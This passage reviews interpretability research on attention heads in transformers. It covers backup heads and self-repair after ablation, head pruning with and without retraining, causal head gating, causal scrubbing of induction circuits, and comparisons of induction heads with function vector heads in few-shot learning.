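The result depends on which heads the experimenter removes. Gong and colleagues searched 5,000 random sets of three heads and kept the 16 that best matched the name movers in depth, damage to the margin, and size of the change in the output. Removing these sets gave an AUC of about 0.40, so general disruption doesn't reveal the backup heads. Normalisation isn't the cause either, because the AUC rose to 0.983 when they kept the normalisation factors at their values from the intact model.

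They also tested whether the selected heads compensate for the loss of the name movers. They ablated the name movers and held the top eight heads at their outputs from the intact model, which prevented these heads from compensating. The margin fell by a further 0.90, compared with 0.57 when they held the eight documented backups fixed and 0.27 for random heads.

Incompleteness here means the difference between how much the circuit and the full model lose when the name movers are removed. It applies the completeness criterion of Wang and colleagues to one set of heads instead of every subset. Adding the top eight heads to a circuit without backups reduced incompleteness from 0.47 to 0.24, while adding random heads gave 0.50. Choosing the heads with the largest effects after the removal, without subtracting their effects in the intact model, reduced incompleteness to 0.18, though only one of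 those eight was a documented backup. Low incompleteness therefore doesn't show that a researcher has found the right heads.

To answer this, Gong and colleagues also ablated each selection together with the name movers and compared the result with ablating the documented backups. The conditional selection differed by 0.99 in margin, random heads by 1.24, and the selection with the lowest incompleteness by 1.71. Their method came closest, but a difference of 0.99 is large when the documented ablation lowers the margin by only 1.30 in total.

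No other model has a documented list of backups, so tests on other models are less direct. In eight models from six families, Gong and colleagues ablated the four strongest induction heads plus ten more chosen by conditional co-ablation, and measured how much worse the models predicted repeated tokens. The damage was 1.9 to 22.5 times as great as with ten random heads. But in three of the eight models, ablating the next ten induction heads did more damage, and a gradient-based score from the intact model did slightly better on average. The method evidently finds heads that matter for induction, but these results don't show that the heads were dormant before the ablation. In a further test across four kinds of heads, the score's average rank correlation with how much of the repair each head carried was only 0.12.

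### Whether a backup belongs in the explanation

A critic could accept these results but object that a head that becomes active only after ablation isn't part of how the intact model works. The intact model gets "Mary" mostly from the name movers, so an account of how it does this can omit the backups. Ablation may also put the model into a state that no prompt could produce. Rushing and Nanda warn that much apparent self-repair may be an uninteresting side effect of this, as the part due to normalisation seems to be.

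The reply is that ablation reveals an ability that these heads already had. Rushing and Nanda observed backup heads moving names in the intact model on more general text. They suggest that a name mover may write a signal that the name has been moved, which keeps later heads from moving it too. Without the name movers, the request for a name would remain and a later head would respond to it. They offer this as speculation and don't report how often the backups move names on ordinary text. On the Mary and John sentences, the backups directly add 0.57 to the margin even without ablation.

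The objection and the reply concern different claims about the unexplained heads. Suppose an explanation includes the name movers but not the backups. The objection supports the claim that all the unexplained heads can be removed while the explained ones keep working. For the backups this is nearly right, because ablating all eight reduces the margin of 2.57 by only 0.30. The reply addresses the claim that the unexplained heads add nothing once the explained ones are damaged. This is false, because the model keeps a margin of 2.29 without the name movers, and ablating the backups as well lowers it to 1.27.

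The drop of only 0.28 also understates the name movers, because other heads replaced most of what they contributed.

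## Deciding whether the rest of the model may adapt

Backup heads compensate for removed heads within a single run, with no change to the model's weights. A model can recover much more if training continues after the removal. Researchers have used three settings. In the first, the weights stay fixed after the removal. In the second, training continues and the weights adjust. In the third, the weights stay fixed, but the experimenter gives each head a gate, a number that scales its output, and fits all the gates together.

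Letting the rest of the model adapt can change the measured effect tenfold. In *When Can Attention Heads Be Statically Defined?*, Li, Tai and colleagues (2026) replaced the attention weights of 36 of a language model's 144 heads with fixed average patterns. This is milder than ablation, because the heads still pass on values from the current text. When they did this between 25% and 60% of the way through training, the finished model's perplexity (the exponential of its loss) was about 0.7% higher than that of an unaltered model. When they did it after training, perplexity rose by 8.2%. The best heads to choose also differed. Choosing heads by the score that best predicted the immediate harm from fixing their patterns did not give the lowest perplexity after further training.

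### Nothing adapts

The best-known studies of removing heads date from 2019, before few-shot prompting became common. They used translation models and BERT, a transformer that needs further training on each task. These models learned their tasks through training rather than from a prompt, so the results are not evidence about in-context learning.

Michel, Levy and Neubig (2019), in *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?*, zeroed heads in trained models. One was an English-to-French translation model with 96 self-attention heads in its encoder, the half that processes the source sentence. They scored translations with BLEU, which measures overlap with a human translation on a scale from 0 to 100. Only 8 of the 96 heads made a significant difference when removed alone, and for four of those the score went up. (At the 1% significance level they used, chance alone would produce about one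 such result in 96 tests.)

To remove many heads at once, they ranked them by how strongly the loss responds to a slight change in the head's output:

I_h = mean over x of |∂L(x) / ∂ξ_h|

where ξ_h multiplies the output of head h and equals 1 in the intact model. Removing heads in this order, from the least important up, had no noticeable cost until about 20% of the translation model's heads were gone, or 40% of BERT's on a task of judging whether one sentence follows from another. After that, performance dropped sharply. Most heads could therefore go alone, but most could not go together.

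In *Revealing the Dark Secrets of BERT*, Kovaleva, Romanov and colleagues (2019) trained BERT on seven language tasks and then "disabled" one head at a time by making it attend equally to every token. A disabled head still passes on an average of the values, so a small effect on the score shows only that the model doesn't need the head's learned attention pattern. On every task, disabling some heads raised the score, by up to 1.2 percentage points for a single head.

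Two of BERT's 144 heads had a readable pattern that linked words with related roles, such as "he" and "agitated" in "He was becoming agitated". Disabling either head did not lower accuracy on any task. For two tasks that involve comparing sentences, the important heads attended to words that occurred in both sentences, which is a sensible strategy. Kovaleva and colleagues found no similar interpretation of the important heads for the other tasks. Wen and colleagues' summary, that the most important heads tended not to be interpretable, is somewhat stronger than these findings.

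Removing a group of readable heads together can severely harm a fixed model's performance. *How Far Does BERT Look At* (2020) reports that a larger BERT stopped working on a question-answering task without the heads that have diagonal attention maps, which attend to neighbouring tokens. Removing all the heads with vertical stripes in their attention maps, where every position attends to the same few tokens, lowered accuracy by less than 1.5%.

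### The weights adapt

In *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention*, Voita, Talbot and colleagues (2019) asked whether the heads they couldn't interpret did vital work that was harder to define. They identified three kinds of encoder heads in English-to-Russian translation models. Positional heads attended most strongly to the same neighbouring position at least 90% of the time. Syntactic heads linked grammatically related words, such as a verb and its subject, clearly more often than a guess based on the usual distance between them. The third kind, a head in the first layer, attended to the rarest words in the sentence.

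They then multiplied each head's output by a gate gᵢ and continued training. Ideally, the training objective would include a penalty for the number of gates that are not zero, known as the L0 norm. A count has no useful gradient, so they made each gate a random variable between 0 and 1 that can equal exactly 0 or exactly 1, and penalised the expected count:

L(θ, φ) = L_translation(θ, φ) + λ Σᵢ (1 − P(gᵢ = 0 | φᵢ))

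Here θ stands for the model's weights, φᵢ sets the distribution of gate i, and a larger λ removes more heads. By the end, nearly every gate was almost always open or almost always closed, which left an ordinary transformer with fewer heads.

In their main experiment, Voita and colleagues let only the encoder's weights and gates change. They froze the decoder, which writes the translation, so that it couldn't compensate for the removed heads. On WMT, a standard translation dataset, the encoder kept 10 of its 48 heads and lost only 0.15 BLEU. On film subtitles, it kept 4 of 48 and lost 0.25. By contrast, when Michel and colleagues removed 80% of the encoder's self-attention heads without retraining the model, the score fell from 36 to around 30. The studies also differ in language, model and method of choosing heads, but these differences seem unlikely to explain such a large gap.

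The specialised heads were the last to be removed. With 17 heads left, the encoder still had every role that Voita and colleagues had identified. As they removed more, some roles moved to other heads, and positional heads began to track grammatical relations as well. Some of the remaining heads therefore had functions they lacked in the original model, so interpreting them reveals less about the original heads. Wen and colleagues argue more generally that if retraining changes the remaining heads too much, they no longer correspond one-to-one to the heads of the original model.

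Voita and colleagues also pruned heads throughout the model and compared the results with new models that had the same number of heads in each layer from the start. The table gives BLEU scores. The three numbers in each row are the head counts for the encoder, the decoder, and the attention from decoder to encoder.

| Dataset | Heads kept | Pruned from the full model | Trained from scratch |
|---|---|---|---|
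| WMT | 48 / 48 / 48 | 29.6 (full model) | – |
| WMT | 14 / 31 / 30 | 29.62 | 29.47 |
| WMT | 5 / 9 / 12 | 28.90 | 28.41 |
| Subtitles | 48 / 48 / 48 | 32.4 (full model) | – |
| Subtitles | 6 / 9 / 13 | 32.27 | 31.84 |

On WMT, a model pruned from 144 heads to 26 scored 0.7 BLEU below the full model, and a model trained from scratch with 26 heads scored 1.2 below it. Extra heads seem to help a model learn even when it can later do without them. Good performance after pruning therefore doesn't show that a model trained without the pruned heads would have done as well.

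In *Understanding Multi-Head Attention in Abstractive Summarization* (2019), Baan, ter Hoeve and colleagues applied the same method to a model that summarises news articles. They removed 34 of the 64 heads they considered, and ROUGE-1, which measures word overlap with a reference summary, fell from 38.76 to 38.67. One of the 34 was a readable head that attended to place names, which they had thought important for summaries. They removed none of the heads that attended to neighbouring words, and these made up almost half of the remaining heads.

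Before pruning, only one head significantly affected ROUGE-1 when removed, and it had been trained specifically to copy words from the article. After pruning, six heads did. The retraining may have made the model rely more on these six heads, or pruning may have removed other heads that could perform the same function, and the experiment doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

### The gates adapt and the weights stay fixed

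Nam, Conklin and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Head Gating*, worked with modern language models, four versions of Llama 3 with 1 to 8 billion parameters. They froze the weights and fitted only a gate between 0 and 1 for each head, using this loss:

loss(G) = −Σ log P(y | x; G) − λ Σ σ⁻¹(G_h)

The first sum runs over prompts x with correct continuations y, and the second over heads. The function σ⁻¹ is the inverse of the sigmoid, cut off at both ends, and it increases as a gate opens. Without the second term, a gate near 1 would be ambiguous, because the head might be useful or might simply have no effect, in which case nothing would push its gate down. Nam and colleagues therefore fit the gates in three steps:

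1. Fit them with λ = 0 to get a common starting point.
2. Continue from there with λ > 0, which pushes gates open, and call the result G⁺.
3. Return to the starting point and continue with λ < 0, which pushes gates closed, and call the result G⁻.

The pressure is weak enough that heads with a clear effect on the task resist it, while the others follow it.

| Class | G⁺ | G⁻ | Score | Expected effect of ablation |
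|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facilitating | High | High | G⁻ | Performance falls |
| Interfering | Low | Low | 1 − G⁺ | Performance rises |
| Irrelevant | High | Low | G⁺ × (1 − G⁻) | No change |

For example, a head with a gate of 0.95 in G⁺ and 0.10 in G⁻ scores 0.10 for facilitation, 0.05 for interference and 0.855 for irrelevance.

To check the classes, Nam and colleagues started from the gates in G⁺, went through the heads in order of each score, and compared the log-probability of the correct text with the head's gate at 0 and at 1. Closing the gates of facilitating heads lowered the log-probability, closing those of irrelevant heads hardly changed it, and closing those of interfering heads raised it until there were no more such heads. This confirms the classes in a model whose other gates have fitted values, but a head's effect could be different in the intact model, where every gate is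 1. Closing a gate is also a zero ablation and has the same problems as other zero ablations.

A head's class often depended on the random seed. On syntax questions, 67.9% of the heads in one 3-billion-parameter model were facilitating in at least one of ten fits, but only 1.5% were facilitating in all ten. On mathematics, 75.1% were facilitating in at least one fit and 24.6% in all ten. Nam and colleagues conclude that the models contain several overlapping sets of heads, each sufficient for the task. A head may therefore be classed as irrelevant in a single fit only because other heads performed the task in that fit.

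They also adapted the method to separate two abilities, learning from examples and following instructions. They fitted some gates to preserve a model's performance when the prompt described a task but destroy it when the prompt gave ten examples, and others to do the opposite. They fitted the gates on five word tasks and tested them on a sixth. When the sixth task was turning singular nouns into plurals, the gates meant to preserve learning from examples left accuracy at 92% with examples (down from 98%) and 0% with instructions. The gates meant to preserve instruction following left accuracy at 0% with examples but only 21% with instructions, so the method did not always separate the two abilities cleanly.

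If every gate must be 0 or 1, fitting the gates means searching for a set of heads S with a high f(S). In *Fewer Heads, Fewer Memories*, Chowdhury and Batista-Navarro (2026) searched GPT-2 XL this way and zeroed 729 of its 1,200 heads. The model's perplexity on Wikipedia text improved from 10.08 to 9.16, whereas zeroing 729 random heads raised it to 146.82. They had fitted the gates on other Wikipedia text, so the improvement may partly come from tuning to that kind of writing.

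Without the 729 heads, though, the model could continue only 473 memorised training passages word for word, down 91.5% from 5,540. When Chowdhury and Batista-Navarro fitted the gates to a different benchmark, they got a different, smaller set of removable heads.

Such a search shows that the trained weights contain some smaller set of heads that can do the task. To test a particular explanation, a researcher would have to fix the gates of the unexplained heads at 0 instead of using the fit to select which gates to close.

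### Used by the model or required for the task

Wen and colleagues conjecture that Kovaleva and colleagues found little connection between readability and importance, while Voita and colleagues found a strong one, because their experiments held different things fixed. The other studies don't fit this explanation neatly. Heads that attend to neighbouring tokens were vital in a BERT that could not adapt, and a summariser that could adapt did not need the readable place-name head. The studies also differed in their tasks, their ways of disabling heads and their standards for calling a head readable.

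But the results are compatible because they measure different things. Suppose a head contributes 6 of a model's margin of 10. Zeroing the head lowers the margin to 4, and further training restores the margin to 10. The recovery shows that the architecture can do the task without that head, but not that the original model did, because the extra training may have created the replacement mechanism.

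An explanation of a trained model describes how it works with its present weights, so a test of its unexplained heads should keep those weights fixed. If the model performs well without those heads, it should also do so after further training, which normally improves performance on the task. But a model that performs well without them after retraining may have relied on them before. Retraining is appropriate for testing whether a smaller model could do the task.

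A researcher who retrains the model anyway after removing the unexplained heads, perhaps to let later layers adjust to the missing outputs, could run a control by removing the explained heads from a second copy and training it for just as long. If the second copy also recovers, the first copy's recovery is no evidence that the unexplained heads didn't matter for in-context learning.

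## Results from small transformers

In a small transformer, a researcher can remove each head in turn, and many groups of heads, in a few minutes. Several teams have done this with the weights fixed. Some found that the model can still do the task without the heads outside the known mechanism. Others found that the model fails at the task without certain heads that have no role in the standard account of induction.

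### A better score from a worse model

Olsson and colleagues trained language models with one to six layers of 12 heads each, some with MLPs and some without. They zeroed one head at a time at many points during training, performing more than 50,000 ablations. In the models without MLPs, almost all in-context learning seemed to come from the induction heads.

Removing most of the other heads raised the in-context learning score, probably by damaging ordinary prediction. The score is how much lower the loss is at the 500th token than at the 50th, which was about 0.4 nats in trained models. In an invented example, removing a head that helps with grammar raises the loss from 3.5 to 3.8 at the 50th token and from 3.1 to 3.3 at the 500th. The difference grows from 0.4 to 0.5, so the model appears to learn more from its context, but it predicts both tokens worse. A head whose removal raises the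 score may therefore help the model predict text without contributing to the improvement that comes with more context.

Olsson and colleagues also froze all attention patterns, so their result can't show that the other heads are unnecessary for directing the induction heads' attention.

Whether a head was an induction head did not always predict the effect of removing it. For each of 10,000 tokens, Olsson and colleagues recorded how the loss changed during the short period of training in which induction heads formed. They then checked whether removing a head reversed those changes. Removing an induction head usually did. In the six-layer attention-only model, removing one other head also reversed them, even though it was not an induction head and developed only in the second half of training. They list this head among their unexplained observations. In the six-layer model with MLPs, removing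 a single induction head shifted the in-context learning score in the wrong direction.

### Retrieving a code word

*Spectral Probe-Circuits* found four essential heads in the first layer of a model with 51 million parameters and eight layers of 16 heads. Yongzhong Xu trained the model on simple stories and inserted a retrieval task into some of them. In these, a sentence gives a secret code, one of 512 words, and a later question asks for it.

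Xu selected the heads without ablating anything. For each head, he collected its outputs at the question over 2,000 prompts and computed the effective number of directions in which they vary:

exp(−Σ pᵢ log pᵢ)

where pᵢ is the share of the outputs' total squared size that lies along the i-th principal direction. A head that writes the same thing whatever the code word is scores 1. As the model learned the task, four heads of the first layer rose from about 2 to between 22 and 25, and no other head changed as much. In the trained model these four put 14% to 27% of their attention on the place where the code word first appeared, while no other first-layer head put more than about 6% there.

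The table gives the results after 4,000 training steps. The harder prompts have a longer gap before the question and contain distracting words.

| Heads zeroed | Accuracy | Accuracy, harder prompts | Loss on ordinary text |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.843 | 0.221 | 1.706 |
| Four selected heads | 0.151 | 0.129 | 1.823 |
| Four other first-layer heads | 0.847 | 0.340 | 1.802 |
| All 16 first-layer heads | 0.129 | 0.132 | 3.963 |

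The four control heads are clearly not needed for the standard retrieval task. They do help the model predict ordinary text, since removing them raises the loss there by 0.096, nearly as much as the 0.117 from removing the selected heads. They may even hurt performance on the harder prompts, where accuracy rises by more than half without them.

Xu concludes that the 12 unselected heads in the layer contribute essentially nothing to retrieval, because removing all 16 heads lowers accuracy only slightly more than removing the selected four. But accuracy had little room left to fall once the four were gone. Removing the four would also hide the contribution of any head that helps them or uses what they retrieve. A better test would remove the 12 and keep the four, but Xu does not report this test.

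The selected heads also overlap in what they do. Removing them one at a time lowers accuracy by 0.012, 0.036, 0.071 and 0.247, a total of 0.366, but removing them together lowers it by 0.692.

Xu got a different result after training the same architecture from another random seed. The selection method picked four heads in the last two layers, and removing them cut accuracy from 0.526 to 0.273. Removing random heads from those two layers left accuracy at 0.518, so the usual matched control suggested that the method had found the right heads. Xu then removed four unselected heads from the first layer, and accuracy fell slightly further, to 0.251. The matched control can't detect these heads because it samples only from the layers of the selected heads.

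Xu chose those four because they had the same numbers as the essential heads of the first model, and he concludes that both models use them. But head numbers do not correspond between models that start from different random weights. Xu also does not report removing other first-layer heads from the second model, so removing any four heads of that layer might have done the same damage.

### A necessary head that does little induction

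Transitive inference means concluding that A ranks above C from the facts that A ranks above B and B ranks above C. Geerts, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Relational reasoning and inductive bias in transformers and large language models*, trained a two-layer transformer with eight heads per layer and no MLPs on a transitive inference task. Each prompt uses a new random ranking of seven images. It lists every pair of neighbours in the ranking, in both orders, with a label of +1 if the first image ranks higher and −1 if it ranks lower. The model then has to label one more pair.

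During training, that last pair was always one of the listed pairs, so the model could find the pair in the prompt and copy its label. It learned to do this but did not learn to infer the order of images further apart in the ranking, except when one of them was at the end. It had previous-token heads in its first layer and induction heads in its second. Geerts and colleagues scored each second-layer head's induction strength as its attention to the correct label minus its average attention to the incorrect ones.

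They then zeroed the second-layer heads one at a time. Only one removal seriously reduced accuracy, and the head in question had a low induction strength. In a second experiment, they kept this head and one other and zeroed the remaining six. The stronger the other head's induction, the better the model did. (The text calls the necessary head "head 4", but the caption for the second experiment says "head 0". The accuracies appear only on graphs.)

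Geerts and colleagues conclude that head 4 "routes essential information" while the induction heads do the matching. The architecture allows little routing in the usual sense. Heads in one layer run in parallel, so head 4 can't send anything to the other second-layer heads, and no further layer follows. A final linear step converts the residual stream into one number, whose sign is the answer. Because the model has no normalisation, each second-layer head adds its own amount to that number.

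Head 4 may supply a constant. Suppose that the first layer and the embeddings always add 2 to the total, head 4 always subtracts 2, and the induction heads together add 1 when the answer is +1 and subtract 1 when it is −1. The intact model is always right. Without head 4, the total is 3 or 1, so the model always answers +1 and gets half the prompts wrong. Removing one induction head doesn't change the sign. If only head 4 and one induction head remain, the result depends on how reliable that induction head is. This constructed model matches the whole pattern of results, although its head 4 carries no information about the prompt.

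Head 4 could also attend to wrong labels and subtract them, as another team has sometimes seen in models with only two labels. Replacing the head's output with its mean would help to show whether it does. If accuracy stayed the same, the head would be supplying a constant. Geerts and colleagues replaced the output only with zeros. Their ablations also come from a single training run, so it is unclear how often such a head develops.

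Another copy of the model, trained on linear regression problems before it was tested on the rankings, did make transitive inferences. It had no clear previous-token or induction heads, and its attention was diffuse. Attention heads are the only way for an attention-only model to move information out of the examples, so at least some of these patternless heads must have moved the information used in the inferences.

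### Induction heads that share a job, and the heads that supply them

Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024), in *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, studied a model of the same shape on a simpler task. Each prompt shows two images, each followed by one of five labels, and then repeats one of the images. The labels change from prompt to prompt, so the model has to find the right one in the prompt. The model reached 99.99% accuracy, and all eight of its second-layer heads did some induction.

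Removing any one of seven of these heads made almost no difference. Without the strongest, head 3, accuracy was still about 98%. Accuracy was also about 98% when head 3 was the only second-layer head left, so head 3 alone and the other seven together are each nearly sufficient for the task. Some of the weaker heads also did fairly well alone. Head 2 reached 75%, compared with 50% for guessing between the two labels in the prompt. Singh and colleagues warn that researchers who remove heads one at a time may dismiss parts of a network that do perform the function.

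To test the claim about training directly, they also trained eight new models, each with a different second-layer head active and the other seven switched off throughout training. All eight learned the task, but somewhat more slowly than the full model. Having several induction heads therefore speeds up learning here but isn't necessary for it.

All of those heads fit the standard account of induction. The first layer is a better place to test heads that don't, because three of its heads attend to the previous token and the other five do not. Singh and colleagues zeroed each group under two conditions. In the first, they held the second layer's attention patterns at their values from the intact run, so the zeroed heads could affect only what the induction heads copy. In the second, they held the second layer's value vectors fixed instead, so the zeroed heads could affect only where the induction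 heads attend.

| First-layer heads zeroed | Accuracy, attention patterns held | Accuracy, values held |
|---|---|---|
| Three previous-token heads | 99.85% | 69.87% |
| Other five heads | 34.27% | 99.32% |
| All eight | 55% | 11% |

The previous-token heads behave as the standard account predicts, and they look dispensable only when attention patterns are held fixed.

Removing the other five heads cuts accuracy to 34%, below the 50% from guessing between the two labels in the prompt, even though the induction heads still attend to the right place. In the textbook account, these five heads should not matter, because the induction head copies the label straight from its embedding. Here the induction heads evidently copy a version of the label that the five heads have modified. Oddly, removing all eight heads does less harm than removing only these five. Singh and colleagues saw other signs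 that the previous-token heads interfere with copying, which would explain the difference.

Zeroing the five heads does not show what they supply. They may add information that depends on the label, or a fixed vector that the second layer relies on after training. Either way, a model with only the previous-token heads and induction heads in place would fail at this task.

### Causal scrubbing

Causal scrubbing tests a whole explanation at once, including its claims about which connections don't matter. The experimenter rewrites the model's computation as separate paths, such as one for the induction heads' queries, one for their keys and one for their values. Paths that are important according to the explanation receive the real text, while every other path receives a different text, chosen at random. If the explanation is right, the model should predict the next token about as well as before.

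The researchers who developed the method tried it on a two-layer attention-only language model with eight heads per layer. From attention patterns, they identified two induction heads and one previous-token head. They measured loss only after tokens for which induction is especially helpful. The intact model's loss was 0.160, and it rose to 0.213 when the induction heads received only the other text. They scored each explanation by how much of this gap it closed:

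recovered = (0.213 − loss) / (0.213 − 0.160)

Their first explanation was the standard one, in which queries and values come only from the token embeddings, and keys come only from the previous-token head, which passes on the preceding token. This explanation recovered 35% of the gap, which corresponds to a loss of about 0.194.

They refined it in three steps. First, they let every first-layer head contribute but took its attention weights from the other text, so that it passed on only what it would add on average from the current or previous token. Next, they let queries and keys draw on the last three tokens instead of one, because an induction head may match several tokens. Finally, when computing the queries, they treated three first-layer heads that attend mostly to copies of the current token as attending only to the current token itself. First-layer heads read only embeddings, so attending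 to a copy has the same result.

| Explanation | Queries only | Keys only | Values only | All together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard account | 51% | 79% | 90% | 35% |
| Adding the average contribution of all first-layer heads | 76% | 86% | 97% | 62% |
| Allowing the last three tokens | 87% | 91% | 97% | 76% |
| Correcting for the three copy-attending heads | 97% | 91% | 97% | 86% |

The researchers could reach 91% by leaving the previous-token head and the three copy-attending heads intact. They considered this less satisfactory because an explanation that leaves more of the model unchanged makes fewer claims that could be proved wrong.

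The largest single error in the standard account concerned the queries. The account ignored the first-layer heads other than the previous-token head, but those heads alter the representation of the current token before the induction heads use it. Most of this alteration is a predictable transformation of the current token, added by heads that attend partly to it. Such heads show no distinctive pattern, but the induction heads adjusted to their output during training and work less well without it. Some of the unrecovered loss may also come from false rather than missing information, because the replaced paths carry activations from another text.

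Adam Scherlis of Redwood Research reports a narrower test on models of this kind in a comment published with the work of Olsson and colleagues. He replaced a head's attention scores with an idealised pattern and compared the result with removing the head. For the previous-token head, attending only to the previous token recovered 99% of the loss. For the induction head, attending to the first token and to exact matches recovered about 65%, and allowing for matches of two tokens in a row added another 10 points. A head with an accepted label can therefore still do a good deal that the label doesn't cover.

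### Heads that matter only at some stages of training

All these results describe a model at one moment and may not hold later, because heads can gain or lose importance as training continues. Singh and colleagues measured how much the first-layer heads contribute to the output directly, rather than through the second layer. Early in training, removing this direct contribution raised the loss. At the end of training, removing it lowered accuracy by only 0.01 percentage points, because the model had switched to induction and the first layer now affected the output entirely through the second.

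The code-word model changed in the other direction. The table gives its accuracy at three points in training, from *Spectral Probe-Circuits*.

| Heads zeroed | Step 800 | Step 4,000 | Step 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.982 | 0.843 | 0.995 |
| Four selected first-layer heads | 0.396 | 0.151 | 0.173 |
| All 32 heads in the last two layers | 0.982 | 0.826 | 0.941 |

At step 800, removing the heads in the last two layers did not lower accuracy on the task. By step 10,000, removing them lowered it by about five percentage points. The effect of removing the four control heads in the first layer also changed during training. On the harder prompts, removing them hardly affected accuracy at step 800, when accuracy was 0.939, but improved it at step 4,000, when accuracy had fallen to 0.221. Researchers who claim that certain heads are not needed should therefore state the checkpoint, and they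 can't assume that a selection of heads made at one checkpoint still holds at another.

### What separates the cases

Much of the disagreement reflects whether the unexplained heads come before the explained ones. A head in an earlier layer can change the queries, keys and values of an explained head, and the heads missing from the standard account did this in both the image-label model and the scrubbed language model. In the first code-word model, the selected heads were in the first layer, so no other head could change their inputs, and the controls proved unnecessary. In the second, the selected heads were near the end, and removing first-layer heads did as much damage as removing the selected ones. These few models also differ in task and training, so the pattern needs more testing before it can be treated as a rule.

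The transitive inference model doesn't fit, since its unexpected head is in the last layer. A missing constant could also explain the damage more easily here than in the other cases, because the head's output is added directly to a sum whose sign decides the answer.

The experiments of Olsson and colleagues can't show whether the unexplained heads matter for in-context learning in language models of this size, because they froze the attention patterns and because of the score they used. A fairer test would remove the earlier unexplained heads together, let the explained heads' attention patterns change in response, and measure performance on a task that the model can't do without its prompt.

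## Results from language models: induction heads and function vector heads

In language models with billions of parameters, researchers have tested the induction account by measuring accuracy on few-shot prompts as well as loss. The first results supported it. Yin and Steinhardt then removed function vector heads, which have no role in that account, and found that few-shot accuracy depended more on them than on induction heads.

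### Early evidence for induction heads

Bansal, Gopalakrishnan and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking the Role of Scale for In-Context Learning*, studied OPT-66B, which has 66 billion parameters and 4,608 heads. Testing every head separately would have taken too much compute, so they ranked the heads with a gradient score like that of Michel and colleagues. They then zeroed the heads 10% at a time, starting with the lowest-ranked, and measured accuracy on 14 tasks with zero, one or five examples in the prompt. Average accuracy changed little until about 70% of the heads were gone. Each combination of task and number of examples had its own ranking, so the heads removed were not the same in every case, though the rankings overlapped.

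A small set of heads scored high on the standard test for induction, which measures attention on repeated random tokens. To see whether these were also the important heads, Bansal and colleagues tracked how much of the heads' total induction score remained as they removed heads, starting with the least important. The total fell steeply only after 40% of the heads were gone, so the least important heads did little induction. They took this as support for the induction account. But accuracy did not fall much until about 70% of the heads were gone, which suggests that the model could also lose some heads with sizeable induction scores. They did not remove the induction heads as a group.

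Crosbie and Shutova (2024), in *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning*, tested whether induction heads matter for in-context learning in two models, Llama-3-8B and InternLM2-20B. They took the 1% or 3% of heads with the highest induction scores in each model (1% is about 10 heads in Llama-3-8B) and replaced their outputs with averages over ordinary English text. As a control, they removed random heads from the same layers.

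In one task, the model had to label strings of letters "Foo" if they repeated a pair, like "X H X H", and "Bar" if they were random. The labels are arbitrary, so the model has to learn them from the prompt. Without examples, it scored about 50%. The table gives accuracy in percent with ten examples.

| Intervention | Llama-3-8B | InternLM2-20B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 91.3 | 88.1 |
| Top 1% of induction heads removed | 59.7 | 73.4 |
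| Random 1% removed | 85.9 | 86.9 |
| Top 3% of induction heads removed | 51.5 | 72.5 |
| Random 3% removed | 79.7 | 84.1 |
| Induction attention blocked in top 1% | 65.3 | 72.1 |
| Induction attention blocked in top 3% | 58.7 | 61.2 |

The drop of 31.6 percentage points in Llama-3-8B was the largest that Crosbie and Shutova found when removing 1% of heads. On another task, the model was given ten examples and had to sort word pairs such as "grape shark" into two categories. Removing 1% of heads lowered its accuracy only from 99.4% to 96.2%, but removing 3% lowered it to 69.4%.

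The last two rows of the table come from an attention knockout test. Crosbie and Shutova left the heads in place but stopped each token from attending to tokens that had followed an earlier token of the same type. For example, the heads could no longer attend from the colon where the model gives its answer to the labels after earlier colons. This did nearly as much harm as removing the heads in Llama-3-8B and usually more in InternLM2-20B, so the heads seem to work mainly through these attention links. However, the test would also remove the input of a head that infers the task from the labels by some other method. Blocked attention also shifts to other tokens, which can add false information and may be why blocking sometimes did more harm than removal.

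Crosbie and Shutova also tested ordinary language tasks, measuring how much better the model did with ten examples than with none. In Llama-3-8B, removing induction heads that made up 1% of all heads cut this gain by 63.8% on a task that required telling subjective sentences from objective ones, while removing random heads cut it by 11.8%. On sentiment classification, the gain disappeared. On hate speech detection, however, removing induction heads reduced the gain no more than removing random heads did. They acknowledge that their tests can't show whether other mechanisms also contribute to in-context learning.

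### How function vector heads are found

Function vector heads are the main alternative to induction heads as an explanation of in-context learning. An experimenter can average each head's output over many prompts for one task, such as giving antonyms, and add the averages from several heads to the model's activations on an unrelated prompt. The model then tends to give antonyms there too. These heads seem to carry information about which task to do, while an induction head carries information about which token to copy.

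Yin and Steinhardt gave every head in their 12 models a score for each mechanism. The models were seven from the Pythia family, four sizes of GPT-2 and Llama 2, and they ranged from 70 million to 7 billion parameters. The induction score comes from the usual test on repeated random tokens, here r₁ to r₅₀ and their repeat r′₁ to r′₅₀:

S_induction(h) = Σᵢ A_h(r′ᵢ → rᵢ₊₁)

A_h is head h's attention weight. Yin and Steinhardt averaged the score over 1,000 random sequences and scaled it to lie between 0 and 1.

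The function vector score takes three steps:

1. Run the model on prompts with ten correct examples of a task t, and average the head's output over them to get ā.
2. Shuffle the answers among the examples, so that "hot" might be paired with "small" and "big" with "cold". The prompt, p̃, no longer shows the task.
3. Run the model on p̃ with ā in place of the head's own output, and measure how far this raises the model's output for the right answer y.

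S_FV(h) = f(p̃ | h := ā)[y] − f(p̃)[y]

This is a form of denoising, except that the experimenter restores an average output instead of the output from one clean prompt. The final score is an average over many tasks.

Seven of the 12 models had no head in the top 2% on both induction score and function vector score. In the other five, between 5% and 15% of the top induction heads were also top function vector heads. The function vector heads tended to be in slightly later layers than the induction heads.

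In the Pythia models, function vector heads also developed later, appearing after about 16,000 of 143,000 training steps, compared with about 1,000 for induction heads. Many heads that ended up as function vector heads had high induction scores early on, which then declined. Yin and Steinhardt saw no head change in the opposite direction. They speculate that learning induction helps the model learn the more complex function vector mechanism. Few-shot accuracy began to rise at about the time the induction heads appeared, so induction may matter more for few-shot learning early in training than it does later. Yin and Steinhardt removed heads only from fully trained models, so they did not test this.

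### Ablation with exclusion

Yin and Steinhardt removed between 1% and 20% of each model's heads, starting with the highest scores, and replaced their outputs with averages over the whole collection of tasks. They measured few-shot accuracy on the 19 tasks held out from the scoring, with ten examples per prompt. (Four of the eight new tasks are variations on older ones, so the separation is less complete than it sounds.)

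Removing function vector heads did more harm than removing induction heads, which in turn did more harm than removing random heads. The difference between the first two shrank as more heads were removed. This would be expected if the two sets of removed heads increasingly overlapped, since many function vector heads rank in the top 10% for induction.

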